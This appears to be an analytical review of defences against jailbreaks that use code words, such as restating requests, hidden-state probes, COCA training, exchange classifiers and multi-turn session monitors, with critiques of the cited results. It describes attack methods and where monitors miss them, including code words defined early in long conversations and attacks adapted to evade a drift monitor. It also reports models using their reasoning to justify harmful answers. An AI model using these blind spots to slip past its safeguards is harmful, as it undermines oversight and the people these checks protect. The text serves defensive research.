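A rule against bicycle advice can't stop a question about "the carrot's chain" unless some part of the system detects that "carrot" means "bicycle". This check can run before the chatbot answers, while it processes the text, or after it has begun to answer.

Researchers have tested most of these defences on jailbreaks that leave words with their usual referents, so a good result doesn't show that a defence would catch a code word:

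| Defence | What it works on | Attacks in the main test |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the request | The prompt | Nine jailbreaks, none with code words |
| Classifier on hidden states | The chatbot's hidden states | Human attackers using any method, with no separate result for code words |
| Training on blended hidden states | The chatbot's parameters | An attack that blends hidden states |
| Training to name concepts | The chatbot's parameters | Six jailbreaks, none with code words |
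| Classifier on the prompt and answer together | The conversation so far | Human attackers using any method, with no separate result for code words |
| Session monitor | Every turn of a conversation | Attacks that build up over several turns |

Blending hidden states comes closest to reinterpretation, but it mixes two whole requests and doesn't give one word a new referent.

### Restating the request

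A model can restate the user's request in plain terms, and a guard model can judge the restatement instead of the original wording. For the message about chaining the carrot to the railings and pedalling it home, a good restatement would be "The user wants to tighten a bicycle chain", which even a keyword filter could block.

The version of SelfDefend that summarises the user's intention checks what words mean in context. In the 2025 survey *SoK*, it did well on requests split into parts but blocked nearly a tenth of the harmless prompts that looked toxic.

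Whether a restatement recovers a code word depends on what the restating model receives and how it rewrites the text:

| How the model restates the request | Restatement | Does the bicycle rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| It reads the whole message and replaces stand-ins | How to tighten a bicycle chain | Yes |
| It reads only the final question | How to tighten a chain on a carrot | No |
| It paraphrases but keeps the user's nouns | How to take up the slack in the carrot's chain | No |
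| It accepts a game's definition of "bicycle" | How to look after a glass bird | No |

The restatement about the glass bird may be accurate, but if the chatbot then gives advice about brakes, only a check on the answer can detect that.

If the restating model fails to decode "carrot", no harm is done as long as the chatbot fails too, because the user then gets an answer about vegetables. Suppose the chatbot decodes 60 of 100 coded messages. A restating model that decodes the same 60 misses none of the dangerous ones. One that also decodes 60, but whose errors are unrelated to the chatbot's, misses about 24 of the chatbot's 60 (40%). This favours using a copy of the chatbot for restating, even though a small guard model would need less compute. The copy could still miss some messages, because the chatbot may decode "carrot" as "bicycle" only while writing its answer.

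When an attacker uses learned or altered vectors, the text contains the real word, so a separate model should restate it correctly. But a copy of the chatbot running with the same vectors could repeat the misreading.

Rewording a prompt without resolving its meaning doesn't seem to help. Pratap and colleagues tested a defence that makes seven rewordings of each prompt, such as paraphrases or translations, and takes a majority vote on the results. Across six open-weight models, jailbreaks succeeded 16.0% of the time with the defence and 13.3% without it. The comparison is rough because the test with the defence included twice as many conversations, but it shows no sign of a benefit. The rewordings preserved the role-play and the harmful request inside it, and a faithful rewording of the carrot message would also preserve the carrot.

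### Classifiers on the chatbot's hidden states

A classifier that works directly on hidden states doesn't need a model to put the meaning into words. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the hidden states by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

A high score means the exchange is probably harmful. The numbers h₁ to hₙ come from every layer of the chatbot, and the probe computes a new score at each token. The probe can therefore use a meaning that becomes readable only in later layers, or only after the answer has begun. If the timing explanation of code words is right, refusal training fails because it can't use meanings that become readable this late.

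The labels used to train the probe apply to whole exchanges, which creates a problem. A forbidden answer about bicycles might open with a sentence about finding a well-lit place to work, and the probe shouldn't learn that such sentences are dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token during training. In simplified form:

weight of token t = exp(score at t) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all tokens

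If three tokens score −2, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%, so the probe learns mostly from the token that already looks harmful and very little from the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises any high score. The researchers also average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that an isolated spike is less likely to cause a refusal.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attack success rate was about 1.4% when the probe used all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and higher whenever it used fewer. This fits the idea that harmful meanings become readable at different depths, but a probe with more inputs might do better anyway.

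The researchers set the probe to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. At that setting, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Chemists can therefore get more refusals than other users even when the overall false-positive rate is low.

The probe adds almost no computation, because the chatbot has already computed the hidden states. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a chatbot with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion. The probe and a separate classifier also made different errors, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

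*SoK* points out that methods like this need access to the model's internals. A company that runs its own chatbot can use a probe, but a developer who rents a closed model usually can't. It is also unclear how well the probe would handle code words that were rare in its training data. Like the harmfulness direction, the probe may partly respond to alarming words.

### Training on blended hidden states

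If code words work because the model blends two meanings, training it to refuse even when the harmful meaning is diluted might help. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried a similar defence against its own attack, which mixes the hidden states of a harmful request with those of a harmless one.

Suppose again that "carrot" has the hidden state (3, 1) and "bicycle" has (1, 5), where the first number is high for food and the second for vehicles. An equal blend of the two is (2, 3). An ordinary chatbot might give bicycle advice at (2, 3) and refuse only closer to (1, 5). Xing and colleagues train the model to respond safely to such blends, and include ordinary requests in the training so that it stays useful.

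The training reduced the average success rate of the researchers' attack from 94.01% to 12.45%, and the trained model refused fewer than 5% of harmless requests. When the researchers left out the part of the training that used blends, the attack still succeeded 85.67% of the time, so the blends account for most of the improvement. When they left out the part that directly raised the probability of words such as "unable", the success rate was 28.34%.

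Xing and colleagues give the rate before training as 93.18% in the text but 94.01% in the table. The table's figure is also the attack's average over several models, but they report training only Llama 2 7B, so the figures before and after training may not describe the same model. This mismatch can't account for a drop of about 80 points, but it makes the drop's exact size uncertain. They also don't report how often the model refused harmless requests before training, so any increase in these refusals is unknown.

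More importantly, the test used the same kind of attack as the training. Someone who can blend hidden states controls the model and could run it without the defence. The training would be more useful if it also protected hosted chatbots against code words, which Xing and colleagues didn't test. But it might make those chatbots refuse harmless requests, because ordinary text produces blends too. A model that refuses at (2, 3) might refuse to help the card player with the Bicycle deck or a parent asking about a carrot-shaped bicycle bell.

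### Training a model to name the concepts in a request

A chatbot can also do the restating itself. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to identify what a request is about before responding. They call the method COCA, short for "concept concentration".

The training data contained 10,000 harmful instructions and 60,000 helpful ones. For the harmful instructions, GPT-4o expanded each standard refusal to include, in a fixed order, reasoning about the request, a list of the concepts in it, a check for unsafe concepts, and the refusal itself. Under the bicycle rule, the list for the carrot message should contain "bicycle repair", and the check should then lead to a refusal.

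Yang and colleagues combined this data with ReFT and LoFiT, two methods that train small changes to a model's internal numbers and leave its original parameters alone. Their idea is that naming the concepts gathers harmful meanings into a simpler pattern, which makes them easier to suppress. The table shows average success rates over six jailbreaks:

| Model and method | Trained on ordinary refusals | Trained on COCA responses |
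|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ReFT | 44.3% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoFiT | 44.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ReFT | 39.5% | 20.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoFiT | 40.0% | 16.9% |

False refusals also fell. On XSTest's safe prompts, the Qwen model's rate dropped from 32.8% to 21.2%, which is still high. Yang and colleagues detected these refusals by matching typical phrases. They count any response that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if it is harmless.

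The best evidence that naming the concepts matters is that attack success rates rose when the researchers replaced the specific reasoning or concepts in the training data with one generic phrase. The increase was 3.5 to 36 percentage points, depending on the attack and on which part they replaced, so the format alone was not enough. If a prompt used a code word, the model would have to name the concept the word stood for, because a list containing only "growing vegetables" would pass the check.

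COCA compares less well with Meta's own chat version of the same Llama model. In this comparison, COCA averaged 10.5% over the six jailbreaks. The paper gives 17.7% for Meta's version, but the six results it lists average 14.8%. COCA's whole advantage comes from one attack, which hides the request in program code. Without that attack, Meta's version averages 4.1% and COCA 5.4%.

Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's answer when its hidden states look harmful, also did well without COCA. It reduced the average to 7.8% on the Llama model, though Yang and colleagues note that the model then sometimes produces nonsense instead of a refusal.

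They also present a theorem to explain why editing hidden states fails without COCA. According to the theorem, outside simple linear cases, no edit can remove every trace of harmfulness and still keep useful information. As stated, this seems to be wrong. For example, a hidden state could have two independent numbers, one for the topic and one for harmfulness. Replacing the harmfulness number with its average would remove every trace of harmfulness and keep the topic, and the theorem's conditions don't exclude this case. Real hidden states may well mix the two too closely for such an edit to work, but experiments would have to show that.

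### Judging the answer together with its prompt

A classifier that reads only the answer is unlikely to flag "Hold the carrot steady and take up the slack a little at a time". Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a riddle in which poetic phrases stand for chemicals. The answer uses the same phrases throughout and makes sense only to someone who has read the riddle.

Their "exchange classifier" is a single classifier that checks the prompt, then checks the answer in small batches as the chatbot writes it, and can stop the answer partway through. Checking the answer should also help with requests that an attacker has split into scattered pieces, because the chatbot often puts the pieces together at the start of its answer.

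Cunningham and colleagues paid people to break four successive systems. They counted a serious breach when one method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The costs are relative to the oldest design:

| System | Serious breaches per million attempts | Share of real queries refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
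| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 19 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One exchange classifier | 9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 9 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Linear probe, then an exchange classifier | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The last system is the production version. The probe monitors all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the exchange classifier, and the system then combines their scores. This uses about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run an exchange classifier on every query.

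The breach rates are based on very few breaches. The oldest system had 13 in 695,000 attempts, and the first exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. If the two were equally strong, a difference at least this favourable to the classifier would still occur about one time in four. The three newer systems together had 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that the newer systems are stronger. But the attackers' questions and rewards changed between tests, and repeated attempts by one person are hardly independent.

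The production system's refusal rate comes from real traffic in December 2025. It includes any harmful queries that the system was right to flag, so the share of queries refused by mistake can't be higher. The published rate for the original system was 0.38%, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that design with separate classifiers, it refused only 0.073% of queries. Reading the prompt and answer together is therefore probably not the main reason for the improvement.

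These classifiers also cover a narrow range of subjects, mainly weapons capable of mass harm. A version that covered every topic a chatbot might refuse would probably make more mistakes, because ordinary conversations come close to those topics more often.

No attacker found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the production system. Experts working outside the paid programme found such methods for the version with two exchange classifiers, though it took considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many attacks using stand-in names or metaphors each system stopped.

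The classifier also has to read back far enough to find where the user introduced the code. The researchers cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens when they tested the probe, so an attack that defines "carrot" at the start of a very long conversation may be harder to detect than those in the tests.

### Watching a conversation over several turns

A session monitor looks for patterns across turns that aren't visible in any single message. *Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called the Semantic Drift Monitor. A small language model turns each exchange between user and chatbot into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures how similar this list is to the average for known harmful prompts. It flags the conversation if the highest similarity so far, the average similarity, or the jump in similarity since the last turn is too large.

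The researchers set these limits so that the monitor would flag at most 5% of ordinary conversations. It then detected 76% of their own multi-turn attacks on GPT-5.1. When they adapted the attack to evade the monitor, it succeeded 43% of the time, up from 26%.

They say the monitor works much better than defences that check one turn at a time, but their other results don't fully support this. On the same model, GPT-5.1, and the same requests, just instructing the model to put safety first reduced the original attack's success rate to 17.6%. The instruction worked much less well on some other models, such as a small Mistral model, where the attack still succeeded 87.6% of the time.

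A false-positive rate of 5% is also high for a system that blocks conversations. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 conversations include 100 attacks, of which the monitor catches 76. It also flags nearly 5,000 ordinary conversations, so only about 1.5% of its alarms are correct. The monitor would be more useful for choosing which conversations a better classifier should examine, as the probe does in Anthropic's system.

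The monitor would probably miss many code words because it converts each turn into numbers separately. "How do I tighten the carrot's chain?" gets the same numbers whether or not an earlier turn explained what "carrot" stood for. The monitor might still react to the sentences that introduce the code, or to an answer that uses the real word.

Pratap and colleagues tested a different monitor, which adds up evidence over time:

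running total = the larger of 0 and (previous total + evidence from this turn)

The monitor raises an alarm when the running total, which cannot fall below 0, passes a limit. If the limit is 3, turns that contribute 1, −2, 1 and 1 give totals of 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the monitor raises no alarm. An attack made up of polite, ordinary-looking turns may never reach the limit.

That mostly happened in their test of 6,000 conversations, each of which split a harmful request over four turns. The monitor flagged only 12.11% of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks. It also flagged 15.1% of the remaining conversations, which Pratap and colleagues report as its false-positive rate. But those conversations appear to be failed attacks rather than ordinary chats, so flagging them wasn't necessarily a mistake.

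The result may also understate what this kind of monitor can do. A keyword scorer rated half of the conversations and a language model rated the other half, but Pratap and colleagues report only the combined figure. A keyword scorer would have almost no chance against a code word. A language model that reads the whole conversation might decode it, but Pratap and colleagues point out that an attacker could also try to manipulate that model. The paper that introduced the monitor reported a success rate of 93% on its own test, though it didn't specify this way of adding up evidence.

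### Does explicit reasoning help?

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can itself add the word "bicycle" to the text, where refusal training can act on it. COCA's results suggest this can help, since specific reasoning about a request's concepts worked better than a generic phrase. In the survey, the guard model GuardReasoner, which reasons before it judges, also let through fewer attacks on average than guard models that give a verdict directly.

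The carrot experiments provide more direct but limited evidence. The reasoning model o1 resisted the attack better than GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as o1 without a separate reasoning stage, so differences in safety training could explain the whole gap. Yona and colleagues may have told some models to skip their reasoning because it interfered with the attack, but they don't report results with and without reasoning for comparison.

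Other results show that reasoning does not guarantee safety. Yang and colleagues ran their six jailbreaks on four leading models of the time. The jailbreaks succeeded most often against the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, at an average rate of 30.4%, compared with 16.4% for GPT-4o and 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the 2026 tests by Pratap and colleagues, all 100 single-message jailbreaks failed against a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but attacks that split a request over several turns succeeded in 75.7% of conversations, the highest rate among the six models tested.

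These comparisons are between models from different developers, so they give little evidence about reasoning itself. In a 2025 paper cited by Kulshreshtha and colleagues, Yong and Bach found that after further training on harmless reasoning tasks, models could use their written reasoning to justify harmful answers. A model might correctly work out that "carrot" means "bicycle" and then justify answering on the grounds that the user has a good excuse.

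Reasoning can therefore make attacks that use code words either more or less successful. It probably helps a model decode the word, which makes a useful answer possible, but it may also make the model more likely to refuse once it has. Suppose a model without reasoning decodes 40% of coded requests and answers half of those, so the attack succeeds 20% of the time. If reasoning raises the decoding rate to 90%, the attack becomes less successful only if the model answers fewer than about 22% of the requests it decodes.

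In some of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, the attack succeeded only slightly more often when the model understood the hidden question. A model that is better at decoding therefore need not be much more vulnerable if its refusal training is good, but developers shouldn't expect reasoning to make up for poor refusal training.

The clearest test would have one model answer the same coded requests with and without written reasoning. Researchers would record whether it decoded each code word and whether it then refused. They should also include harmless nicknames, such as a cake that a family calls "the bomb", because a model that refuses whenever a noun is used oddly would do well on the coded requests but frustrate users by refusing harmless ones.
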